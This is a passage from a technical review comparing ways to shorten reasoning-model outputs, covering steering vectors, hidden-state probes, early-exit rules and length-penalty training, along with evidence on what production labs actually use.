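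FlowSteer, the method of Li and colleagues, replaces the vector with a small neural network. Subtracting averages lines up only the centres of the two sets of states and ignores their shapes. FlowSteer instead learns a path for each state. In training, it takes a verbose state x₀ and a concise state x₁, picks a point between them,

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁,

and teaches the network to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀, from x_t and t. During generation, the system starts from the current state and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Since the network sees many overlapping pairs, it learns an average direction for each region, and the resulting paths can curve.

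FlowSteer's steered states were on average 5.4 times closer to the concise states than SEAL's, by three measures of distance. Its advantage in token savings was much smaller. Across five benchmarks on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, FlowSteer saved 22% of tokens, compared with 14% for SEAL, and was slightly more accurate. On QwQ-32B, FlowSteer saved 9.6% and the Chain of Draft prompt saved 9.2%. The prompt produced answers faster, in 178 seconds on average against 190, because FlowSteer's extra network slows generation. FlowSteer's average accuracy on QwQ-32B was 2.9 points higher than the prompt's, but four competition problems account for most of that difference, and Li and colleagues ran each method only once.

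Hou and colleagues leave a state alone unless it strays. They gave the model the correct answer to each of 300 MATH questions, asked for a concise derivation, and recorded the hidden states at its paragraph breaks. Compressed to between 10 and 16 dimensions, these states form a compact cluster, while the states from ordinary reasoning scatter around it. Eight flat boundaries fence off the cluster. If a compressed state z falls outside the fence during generation, the system moves it to the nearest point inside:

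z* = the point u that minimises ‖z − u‖², subject to w_m·u + b_m ≤ 0 for each boundary m.

It then applies only that correction to the full hidden state, which preserves the information outside the compressed dimensions. Precomputing the solutions keeps the overhead low. On MATH-500, the time per request fell by 25–38%.

Hou and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, and included a plain prompt for concise reasoning. Averaging the six savings for each model gives:

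| Model | Concise prompt | Steering by projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 16.8% | 32.9% | 16.1 points |
| DeepSeek 7B | 11.0% | 28.2% | 17.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 23.1% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.4% | 19.9% | 2.5 points |

Steering was also about a point more accurate than the prompt on Qwen3-14B. The method clearly works, but on the newer models it adds little over a one-sentence instruction. It adds more on the distilled DeepSeek models, perhaps partly because they follow instructions about length poorly. If so, papers that test only those models overstate how much steering would add to a current one.

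### Building a direction from edited explanations

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) contains the most thorough test of steering against simple alternatives. Its method, "Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer", also relies more heavily on interpretability than the other methods do. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of models trained together. One model writes an English explanation of a hidden state, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that explanation.

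Vitenko trained such a pair on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it to a single solution of an AIME problem. The solution contained 35 places where the next paragraph opened with a word of doubt, such as "Wait" or "But". For each place, the first model wrote an explanation e whose last paragraph predicted what would come next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with a fixed text about continuing the derivation, which gave an edited explanation e′. The second model, written R here, turned both versions back into hidden states:

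δ = R(e′) − R(e).

Scaling the 35 differences to the same length and averaging them gives one direction, N, also scaled to length 1. During generation, VERS adds it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N.

At full strength (α = 1), the added vector has the same norm as the hidden state. Generation does not use the two explanation models.

Vitenko checked that single edits did what their text described. Just before a "Wait" paragraph, Qwen3-1.7B went on to express doubt in 96.5% of continuations. One edit at quarter strength lowered this to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1%. (The 96.5% contrasts sharply with the 17% that Zhuang and colleagues found. They used another model and another definition of a reflective step, so unstable reflection points may not be a general problem.)

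Over whole answers, three random directions at full strength left the length unchanged or increased it. On MATH-500, they made answers 5–8% longer. VERS therefore doesn't save tokens merely by disturbing the model.

It is less clear whether the explanations matter. Vitenko also built an ordinary difference-of-means vector from 297 solutions. On MATH-500, it reduced token use by 20.1% and accuracy by 1.45 points, while VERS reduced them by 31.3% and 3.05 points. Vitenko did not test whether the second model could produce an equally good direction from handwritten text, without an explanation of a real hidden state. The explanations are also weaker on reasoning, where this method needs them. The pair captured only 30% of the variation in hidden states there, compared with 63% on ordinary text.

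### Against a prompt

The plain alternative was a system prompt asking the model to solve concisely and avoid repeating calculations or explanations. Vitenko ran both methods on the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions, four times each. The "easy" questions in the table are 997 that the model had solved in all four earlier attempts.

| Questions | Accuracy before | VERS: tokens saved | VERS: accuracy | Prompt: tokens saved | Prompt: accuracy |
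|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,319 | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 | 34.9% | −0.09 |
| 997 easy | 99.1% | 42.6% | −1.03 | 36.6% | −0.98 |
| Other 322 | 63.3% | 51.0% | −0.16 | 32.1% | +2.64 |

On the full set, VERS cuts token use by about 11 percentage points more than the prompt does, which is a larger gain than most of those from probes. But on the 322 harder questions, the prompt made the model more accurate, and VERS scored 2.80 points below the prompt. An operator who cares about those questions might reasonably choose the prompt, which also works on models whose internals the operator can't access.

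The trade-off is the same on MATH-500, where the prompt shortened reasoning by 23.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while VERS at full strength shortened it by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. As the next comparison shows, VERS at half strength keeps most of the reduction in length and loses less accuracy. Comparing half strength with the prompt would be fairest, but Vitenko did not run that test.

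### Against word bans, SEAL and early exit

Vitenko compared VERS with published methods on 400 other MATH questions, again using Qwen3-1.7B and four attempts per question. The matched ban blocks words of doubt only where VERS would steer, while the global ban blocks them everywhere. The token count for DEER, which stops the reasoning when a trial answer looks confident, includes those trial answers.

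| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.12 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.62 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.75 |
| SEAL, default | 16.4% | −1.06 |
| Matched word ban | 24.8% | −2.62 |
| Global word ban | 30.5% | −5.06 |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.94 |

Half-strength VERS clearly beat tuned SEAL, saving 11 points more at about the same accuracy. It also saved 5 points more than the matched ban, and its estimated accuracy was 1 point higher, though the accuracy difference could be due to chance. The ban therefore comes close to VERS without using hidden states, but it has odd side effects. On one problem, the model could no longer write "Wait" and kept checking its work in Chinese.

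DEER saved the most tokens, and its accuracy was no worse than that of full-strength VERS. Compared with half-strength VERS, it saved 8 points more but its estimated accuracy was 1.3 points lower, so the choice between them depends on how much the operator values accuracy. Vitenko measured tokens rather than time, which favours DEER because its interruptions can slow generation considerably.

Another of Vitenko's experiments gives the best argument for steering over stopping. On 387 questions, mostly from GSM8K and chosen to include many that the model often gets wrong, it reasoned until four trial answers in a row agreed. From that point, it either stopped or continued:

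| After the answer settled | Accuracy | Further reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| End the reasoning and write an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Continue normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Continue with VERS | 53.0% | 588 |

VERS removed three quarters of the reasoning that looked finished, with almost no change in estimated accuracy, although such reasoning can still correct mistakes. The estimate is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so VERS could still have caused a moderate loss. The answers settled early, after about 540 tokens, and a stricter stopping rule would presumably have made any loss smaller.

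### Larger models and harder problems

Training the explanation models takes a lot of compute, so Vitenko did it only for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and transferred the direction N to larger ones. Vitenko ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression to predict the large model's hidden states from the small model's. Applying this map to N gives a direction for the large model. The operator still has to tune the steering strength.

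On the same 400 MATH questions, the mapped direction cut token use by 31.9% on Qwen3-8B, 30.2% on a 30-billion-parameter model and 35.1% on a 235-billion-parameter model. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer, so the maps alone don't explain the reduction. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three models. But the models answered at least 97.8% of these questions correctly without steering, so the test could hardly detect damage to reasoning on harder problems.

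Competition problems did reveal it. On 128 of them, VERS lost accuracy at every size and saved far fewer tokens:

| Model | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

A larger model doesn't reliably avoid the loss of accuracy. On the two smaller models, Vitenko also tested four methods besides VERS (SEAL, the matched ban, DEER and the difference-of-means vector), and each had a lower estimated accuracy than the unsteered model. The loss grows with difficulty even within MATH-500, where full-strength VERS lost nothing on the easiest of the five levels and 8.2 points on the hardest.

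### Useful checks and useless ones

This probably happens because the steering removes checks that would have found an error. The formula for VERS does not depend on whether the current answer is right, so the model gets the same push away from doubt whether it is about to verify a correct sum for the third time or notice a mistake.

Vitenko tried to separate useful doubt from redundant doubt. He requested trial answers before and after each of 43,539 episodes of doubt in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. Only 1.8% of the episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 41.4% the answer was right and didn't change, and in 55.6% it was wrong before and after. He then built one direction from the useful episodes and another from the redundant ones. The two were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 (1 means the same direction). Steering with a direction built only from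 redundant doubt therefore suppresses useful doubt just as strongly. The average difference between doubting and carrying on seems to capture the act of doubting but very little about the reason for it.

The hidden states do contain some of the missing information. A probe applied to them at each paragraph break predicted, with an AUC of 0.84, whether a useful check would follow. Vitenko used the probe to switch off steering whenever a useful check looked likely, and compared this with switching off steering at random for about the same share of paragraph breaks. The probe version was no more accurate than the random one and saved fewer tokens (20.1% against 29.5%).

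The probe had an AUC of 0.84, but useful checks begin at only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks. It switched the steering off at the 10% of breaks with the highest scores, which caught 37% of the useful checks on held-out solutions. By these figures, fewer than 2% of the breaks it flagged came just before a useful check. In the live test, it preserved twice as many useful episodes as random switching, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones. A much better probe might succeed, but it would have to be very precise.

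Tu and colleagues' DyCon instead varies the control by difficulty. It uses a linear regression on the hidden state at each paragraph break to predict how much reasoning remains. The less it predicts, the more it lowers the scores of reflective words, which leaves the model less free to reflect. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept its accuracy of 92.0% with 19% fewer tokens, while a uniform word ban cut token use by 32% but lowered accuracy to 89.6%. This is a sensible use of a probe, although DyCon, like a correctness probe, will tend to let a hopeless search continue.

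### The missing comparison with trained models

Nearly all of this evidence compares steering with other methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Hou and colleagues explicitly exclude training-based methods, calling them costly and "orthogonal to inference-time interventions". Li and colleagues leave out models trained by reinforcement learning for the same reason, and note that the SEAL paper did too. The main results for ASC compare it with prompts, early exit and SEAL, but not with a model trained to be brief. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Tu and colleagues compare their method with eight others, none of which retrains the model.

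"Orthogonal" here means that an operator could use both approaches at once. This is true, but the savings may overlap, since training may already have removed the redundant checks that steering suppresses. A stronger argument is that a steering vector needs perhaps a hundred solved problems and a few minutes of computation. This matters mainly to people who run open-weight models on a small budget. A company that can change its own model's hidden states can usually retrain the model too, and the cost of training is small when spread over billions of requests. Some steering methods also need training of their own. FlowSteer's network takes up to a day to train on one processor for a 32-billion-parameter model, and the explanation models behind VERS were trained on about 900,000 text samples.

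Vitenko comes closest to filling the gap. In a study of whether models can learn from steered solutions, he also trained Qwen3-1.7B to prefer its own short correct solutions to its long ones, without steering. On the same 400 MATH questions, this saved 23.0% of tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy (+0.1 points), while half-strength VERS saved 29.8% and lost 1.6 points. With Qwen3-8B, similar training saved 8.5% on another set of MATH questions, compared with 31.9% from steering.

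This training was light, however, as the 8-billion-parameter model was trained just once on each of 2,477 pairs of solutions. The reinforcement learning recipe in *DLER* shortened the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers by 69% and slightly raised its accuracy. On the same model, SEAL shortened them by 21% on MATH-500, FlowSteer by 22% across five benchmarks and the projection method by 28% across six. The test sets and length limits differ, so the gap is approximate, but it is much too wide for those differences to explain easily.

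## Whether internal methods still help a model already trained to be brief

A lab would usually be adding a probe or a steering vector to a model that already has length training and an effort setting. The method would save less if training had already removed many of the tokens it would cut.

### How savings overlap

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens per question. Length training cuts this to 5,000, and a probe would have saved 3,000 on the model before that training. These figures are invented, but halving the output is realistic. In *S-GRPO* (2025), a plain length penalty reduced average output by 34% to 60% in four tests.

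Let t be the share of tokens that training removes (0.5), s the probe's saving on the untrained model (0.3), and o the share of the probe's 3,000 tokens that training has already removed. The probe's saving on the trained model is then

s′ = s(1 − o) / (1 − t).

| Overlap o | Tokens the probe can still remove | Saving on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 of 5,000 | 6% |
| 50% | 1,500 of 5,000 | 30% |
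| 0% | 3,000 of 5,000 | 60% |

In the first row, training and the probe both mainly remove repeated checks, so little is left for the probe to remove. In the second, training has removed the tokens the probe would target at the same rate as all the others, so the savings multiply, leaving 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the original tokens. In the last row, the two methods remove entirely different tokens, so the savings add. All three rows assume that the probe works as well on the trained model as on the original, which it may not, because training also changes the hidden states.

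Some evidence about which row is closest to the truth comes from *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), the source of Laser, one of the penalties in the *DLER* comparison. Before training, a small DeepSeek model reflected repeatedly on the question "1+1=?", and afterwards it simply answered. The trained model also replaced wordy explanations with formulas. Early exit and steering away from doubt would have removed much of the same reflection, but early exit can't make the remaining sentences terser. The effects of training and these internal methods therefore probably overlap a lot, but not completely.

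Training can also teach a model when to stop. *Step-GRPO* (2026) cuts some attempts short during training so that the model learns from reasoning chains that are short and still correct. Without those truncated attempts, a penalty on reasoning steps still reduced length, but accuracy fell.

Chains that are short for reasons other than training for brevity give a hint of what happens when little is left to cut. On GSM8K, the two distilled DeepSeek models that Dong and colleagues tested finish their reasoning in fewer than 200 tokens and work out most of the problem in the answer. The trial-answer rule, which did much better on average, saved 8.2% with one of these models and nothing with the other.

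### Early exit on a model with effort settings

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would measure what a probe or steering vector adds to a model trained to be brief, such as AdaptThink or one of the DLER models. Dong and colleagues applied their stopping rules to AdaptThink's base model, not to AdaptThink itself. There also seems to be no public test of a probe or steering vector on a low-effort mode or on DeepSeek-V4.

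*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest evidence on this question. This audit tested many stopping rules on five models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at high effort. The team recorded each chain of reasoning once and tested every rule on that recording. Two of the rules, Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, read hidden states, and the team retrained both on mathematics problems.

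Their efficiency score compares each rule with an oracle that uses hindsight to pick the shortest budget that gives a right answer. The score is the share of the accuracy gap between no reasoning and the oracle that the rule closes, multiplied by the oracle's token use divided by the rule's. A perfect rule would score 1. The results for gpt-oss-20b, with accuracy first and the score in brackets, were:

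| | Mathematics and science | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| DEER (trial answers) | 77.3% (0.381) | 52.8% (0.074) | 59.4% (0.095) |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1% (0.216) | 45.8% (0.104) | 60.2% (0.119) |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0% (0.089) | 41.0% (0.051) | 54.9% (0.036) |

On mathematics and science, both hidden-state rules lost far too much accuracy to be useful. Thought Calibration did better on factual questions, where it scored higher than all eight rules that read only outputs. However, reasoning of any length helped little there, since the model got 53.6% right without it. On code with a Gemma model, Thought Calibration had the best score of any single rule (0.468, against at most 0.303 for the others), and its accuracy was 2.8 points below that of full reasoning.

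These results can't establish how much a probe adds to effort training. High effort has the most waste to remove, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't test medium effort, which an operator could have used instead. The hidden-state rules also did badly on mathematics with a distilled DeepSeek model, so their problems with gpt-oss may be due more to how well the probes were trained than to the model's effort setting.

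### Deep-thinking tokens

An internal signal might be more useful for choosing between chains than for cutting one short. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, looked for a measure of effort that would predict accuracy better than the number of tokens does. A language model's last step turns the final layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Applying the same step to an earlier layer gives a provisional prediction, and the researchers measure how far this is from the final one:

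D_l = JSD(p_L, p_l).

Here p_l is the prediction at layer l, p_L is the prediction at the last layer, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two are identical. A token settles at the first layer where D_l is at most 0.5. A token that settles in roughly the last 15% of layers counts as a deep-thinking token. In the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, this means layer 31 or later. Words such as "and" tend to settle early, while the results of calculations settle late.

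The team sampled 25 answers to each question, sorted them into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens, and correlated that share with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.69 over eight model settings and four benchmarks, compared with 0.59 for a measure that favors shorter answers and 0.61 for the best confidence measure based on output probabilities.

The averages hide a difference between effort levels. Averaging the published correlations for the two gpt-oss models gives:

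| Effort setting | Shorter output | Lower output entropy | More deep-thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Medium | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| High | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

At low effort, length barely helps identify correct answers, while the internal measure still works. This is the best sign that internals provide extra information once a model is brief. But entropy, which needs only output probabilities, does nearly as well at low effort and better at medium. Each underlying correlation is also computed from only five points, so the smaller differences between measures may be noise.

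The team used the measure to save tokens, in a method called Think@n. The model starts 48 answers to each question and pauses after 50 tokens. It finishes only the half with the most deep-thinking tokens, then takes a majority vote among them. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, this averaged 85.7% over the four benchmarks, compared with 84.8% for a vote over all 48 answers, and used about half as many tokens. Voting over the shortest half scored 81.5% and saved only about 15%, because many answers have to run for a long time before it is clear which are shortest. Selecting by output confidence after 50 tokens used about as many tokens as Think@n and scored 83%.

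So the internal signal scored 4 points higher than length and between 2 and 3 points higher than confidence. The halved compute is less impressive, since it comes from dropping half of the answers. A vote over 24 answers chosen at random would use about the same compute, but the main comparison leaves it out. The team also chose the 50-token cutoff on AIME 2025, where Think@n then showed its largest gain over the other methods. The approach helps only operators who generate many answers to the same question.

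### Internal signals in the training reward

A developer can also use the model's internals during length training to decide which steps to penalize. The trained model then runs without a probe or steering vector.

*ATTNPO* (2026) uses attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens the model draws on. It looks for heads that focus on essential reasoning steps and ignore redundant ones while the model writes its final answer. It then scores each step by how much attention these heads give it, and uses the scores to guide training.

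Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, intervened on the model's weights. For each step in 1,000 correct solutions, they briefly trained the model to make that step less likely, then measured how much the model's confidence in its current answer changed. They labelled the 40% of steps with the largest effect as important. Doing this throughout training would take too much compute, so they trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels from the text.

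The training method, IGPO, uses the reward from TLMRE, a plain length penalty, but changes how it applies to the steps of correct answers. If a correct answer has a positive advantage, IGPO gives its unimportant steps only part of that advantage. If the advantage is negative, usually because the answer is too long, IGPO does not penalize the important steps.

The comparison covers many methods trained from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Averaging five of its mathematics benchmarks gives:

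| Method | What guides the penalty | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 65.8% | 7,733 |
| TLMRE | Length | 70.2% | 4,977 |
| Laser-D | Length, with an adaptive target | 69.0% | 3,998 |
| DECS | Text, by finding where the answer appears | 68.0% | 3,715 |
| AttnPO | Attention | 69.3% | 3,418 |
| IGPO | Interventions on weights | 70.1% | 2,936 |

IGPO, which uses an internal signal, used 41% fewer tokens than the length-based TLMRE at practically the same accuracy. AttnPO used 31% fewer and lost about a point of accuracy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, IGPO used 18% fewer tokens than TLMRE on six benchmarks.

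These gains depend heavily on the baseline. Against DECS, which doesn't need access to the model's internals, IGPO's advantage shrinks to 21% and AttnPO's to 8%, though both were more accurate. The comparison also leaves out DLER, which used plain truncation to shorten the same model's answers by 69% without losing accuracy. DLER's test sets aren't quite the same, so it hasn't been shown to beat IGPO. But a better training recipe for a crude penalty seems to help at least as much as knowing which steps matter. The two might well work together, and testing that would be more informative than another comparison with TLMRE.

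It is also unclear how much of IGPO's gain depends on using the model's internals. Replacing the intervention on weights with a simpler perturbation gave similar accuracy and only somewhat longer answers, and the predictor that guides training takes only text as input.

In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) added an internal signal to DECS, a strong length-training method. They reduced its penalty by up to 10% on chunks that set up the reasoning, rather than carry out calculations or change approach. One version recognised these chunks from changes between adjacent hidden states. Another used a simple classifier of words and letter sequences, trained on 300 labelled chunks. Both versions also penalised exact repetition slightly more.

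On a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, DECS averaged 7,188 tokens. The hidden-state version averaged 7,106, or 1.1% fewer, and the text version 6,963, or 3.1% fewer. All three answered about 62.07% of questions correctly. The text classifier could give a chunk several labels and the hidden-state classifier only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of signal. Still, the hidden-state version's saving is close to the high-overlap case in the invented example, and the simple text classifier saved more.

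### Training on steered solutions

A model trained on steered solutions could keep the shorter style without any change to its hidden states at run time. Vitenko tested this with VERS, the steering method built from edited explanations. Qwen3-8B wrote four ordinary and four steered solutions to each of several thousand MATH questions. Vitenko trained one copy of the model to reproduce the shortest correct ordinary solution to each question, and another to reproduce the shortest correct steered one. Two more copies learned from pairs of solutions, most of which contrasted a short correct solution (ordinary or steered) with a long ordinary one.

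The table gives the tokens saved and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, against the original model. None of the students used steering during the test.

| Training | 1,000 mixed questions | 400 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy short ordinary solutions | 0.2% (−0.52) | 2.1% (−0.88) |
| Copy short steered solutions | 33.2% (−0.85) | 28.7% (−1.44) |
| Prefer short ordinary solutions | 8.5% (−0.12) | 7.7% (−0.25) |
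| Prefer short steered solutions | 9.7% (−0.40) | 9.7% (−0.50) |

When the students simply copied solutions, steering accounted for nearly the whole saving. The shortest of four ordinary solutions is apparently not short enough to teach brevity. On the mixed questions, the student that copied steered solutions cut its doubting paragraphs from 21.5 per answer to 1.7. It shared steering's weakness, losing 4.5 points on a set of competition problems while saving 15.7% of tokens.

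Steered data added almost nothing once the training itself rewarded brevity. The student trained to prefer steered solutions wrote 1.2% fewer tokens than the one trained to prefer ordinary solutions on the mixed questions, a difference that could be chance, and 2.2% fewer on the hard ones. With Qwen3-1.7B, the student trained to prefer steered solutions gave answers 6–11% longer. Vitenko trained each student only once, and the preference training was light, so the result is suggestive at best.

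Vitenko also didn't compare the large saving from copying with an obvious alternative, which is to train a student on the short correct solutions a model writes when asked to be concise.

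## What is known about use in production

None of the developers discussed here has reported using probes or steering vectors to shorten reasoning in a product. How strongly this suggests that they don't use them depends on what each developer would have disclosed. Experiments can show whether an internal method would help a company, but they can't settle whether any company uses one. A lab may have a better probe than any in the literature, or may have tried several and dropped them.

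### Where adoption would show up

Five kinds of public material could reveal that a company uses such a method.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reports | The training and serving methods the developer thinks important | Minor components, failed attempts, changes after release |
| System cards, which cover a model's tests and risks | Safety measures, including monitoring | How the company keeps reasoning short |
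| Product documentation | The controls customers get, and sometimes how they reach the model | Anything that runs behind the interface |
| Code in serving engines | What an operator could run | Whether anyone switches it on, and what private engines contain |
| Statements by staff | That a company values a line of research | Usually the method, the model and the size of the gain |

Token counts are a weaker clue. If a closed model reasoned in far fewer tokens than open models of similar ability, an unpublished method might be the reason. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI published average output lengths on seven benchmarks. Averaging those gives about 14,000 tokens for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 17,700 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 24,000 for Moonshot's own K2.5. Gemini was also more accurate than DeepSeek's model on all seven. But the gap between the two open models is larger than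 the gap between DeepSeek's model and Gemini, so ordinary differences in training could easily explain Gemini's brevity. (The models also divide text into tokens differently.)

### What open-weight developers credit

Developers that release their weights have good reason to describe a method that works, since the description is a large part of what earns them recognition. Moonshot gives a specific account of how it shortened reasoning. It had found that models trained under rigid token budgets kept their clipped style even when they were later allowed more tokens, and so did worse on complex problems. Its remedy, called Toggle, switches between two rewards every few training updates. In the budget phase, an answer receives

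R = r if ℓ ≤ B or a < λ, and R = 0 otherwise.

Here r is the ordinary reward, ℓ the number of tokens, B the budget for that question, a the model's average accuracy on it, and λ a threshold. The budget therefore applies only to questions the model already answers well. In the other phase, the model receives r for any answer up to the maximum length, so it keeps practicing long reasoning. Moonshot sets B once, at the start of training, from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. If those answers took 4,000, 6,000 and 9,000 tokens and the developer chose the median, B would be 6,000.

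Toggle, a training method that needs only token counts and graded answers, cut the output of Moonshot's K2 Thinking model by 25–30% with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated verification and mechanical calculation became much rarer. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened answers to science and general-knowledge questions. The savings are about as large as many of those reported for steering, though most steering papers use far smaller models. Both methods save tokens partly by reducing repeated checks.

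For Kimi K3, a much larger model released in July 2026, Moonshot again credits training and architecture. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency (roughly, how much ability the model gets from a given amount of computation) to a new architecture and better training and data recipes. The developers trained versions of the model at low, high and maximum effort in several domains, then distilled them into one, according to a summary of *Kimi K3*. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes the model's low price to a more efficient form of attention and to caching, which lets the system reuse text it has already processed.

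In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu, another Chinese developer, describes training its model with fine-tuning, several stages of reinforcement learning and a final round of distillation. Users can switch the model's reasoning off for simple requests and on for hard ones, turn by turn. In coding sessions, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning instead of redoing it.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no new post-training algorithm and attributes essentially all of the gains from post-training to larger and better collections of tasks and practice environments. Merging models from separate training runs also improved token efficiency. DeepSeek focused mainly on processing input more efficiently, because agents repeatedly feed long histories back into the model. It redesigned the network to use 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, and cut the memory needed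 per token to about a quarter of its predecessor's. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* already needed only 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 with a million tokens of context. DeepSeek credits this saving to the model's attention design and number formats.

Reflection makes a similar claim for Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model needs a third to a quarter of the inference compute of many comparable models. Reflection attributes Beam's serving speed to designing the model around the hardware, storing numbers at low precision, and using a small draft model to propose tokens.

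None of these accounts attributes an efficiency gain to a probe, a steering vector or any other finding from interpretability. A long report might omit a minor component or mention it only in passing, but its summary would almost certainly include a large saving, along with the attention designs and number formats.

Interpretability could also influence a production model in ways that even a candid report would not mention. An engineer who has read that models recheck settled answers might add a length penalty to reduce the rechecking, and the report would then describe only the penalty. Interpretability probably deserves little credit in such a case, because anyone who reads a few chains of thought can see the rechecking.

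### What serving engines offer

Most operators of open models run them with a serving engine, a program that schedules requests and manages memory. The main open-source engines are vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. All three can separate a model's reasoning from its answer, and vLLM and SGLang also let operators cap the length of the reasoning. These features need only the markers around the reasoning and a token counter. Operators who want to stop the reasoning based on a signal from the model's hidden states apparently have to add that rule themselves, as Tencent's team did when it built SpecExit into vLLM.

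Engines already use hidden states to save money in another way. Kimi K3 uses speculative decoding in the style of EAGLE-3, in which the draft model takes the large model's hidden states as input. This shows that an engine can read hidden states and still serve quickly. Interpretability deserves little credit for this, because the draft model learns to predict tokens by ordinary training and nobody has to know what the hidden states represent. Speculative decoding makes each token cheaper without reducing the number of tokens.

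### Controls at closed labs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish much less about training, so their product documentation is a more important source. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* covers effort levels and prompts, not steering vectors. Customers choose one of up to five levels, from "low" to "max", and can also add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Answer directly without deliberating." A hard cap applies to the whole output, with no separate budget for thinking tokens.

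The system writes the effort value into the prompt, so changing the effort partway through a conversation invalidates the cache. Claude therefore receives the setting as text, as DeepSeek's model does, and must have learned in training how to respond to it. Anthropic could also use a probe that monitors the reasoning and ends it early, and would have no need to mention it in a guide for customers.

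OpenAI's effort setting looks similar from the outside, and Gemini also has reasoning levels. Neither interface shows how the company trained its model to follow the setting or what else runs on its servers.

### Statements by lab leaders

In an interview with Bill Gates, excerpted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised recent interpretability work and called the little that researchers do understand "very helpful in improving these things". This remark comes closest to a claim of practical benefit.

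Altman gave no method, model or measurement. "Improving" could refer to accuracy, safety, debugging or cost. Gates then suggested that understanding would allow far better training efficiency and accuracy, and Altman agreed completely, but they were talking about the future. Altman argued that engineers often discover something that works before anyone knows why, and improve it greatly once scientists can explain it.

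The remark also predates OpenAI's release of o1 later in 2024, so it can't mean that interpretability had reduced the cost of running a commercial reasoning model. The podcast came out on 11 January 2024, according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024), and most of it was recorded before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In the same conversation, Altman described GPT-4's reasoning as extremely limited and named reasoning as an area for future progress.

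Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. One example is mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations. The main goal is to diagnose deception, security weaknesses and other faults in a model. Amodei concedes that there is still a gap between the theory and its practical value. The essay doesn't propose using interpretability to make reasoning more efficient. Amodei was trying to persuade rivals to invest in interpretability, so he might well have mentioned this use if it were already saving money, though a company might also prefer to keep such an advantage quiet.

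### Probes that do run in production

At least one large lab, Google, has deployed probes in public versions of its commercial model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this kind, which read Gemini's hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper also cites two studies by Anthropic researchers, which found that probes are promising for detecting misuse and need little compute, but these studies don't prove that Anthropic uses probes in Claude.

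The main argument for these probes is their low cost. Having a second language model read every request could double the cost of the service if that model were as capable as the first. A probe uses hidden states that Gemini already computes, so it adds almost no cost. In Google's tests, the best probes performed about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Letting the probe decide clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

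So Google will take the trouble to run probes when the benefit is clear. Even a good probe for shortening reasoning would add much less than a misuse probe does, because a misuse probe replaces something expensive, while a reasoning probe competes with an effort setting that is already in the model and adds no running cost.

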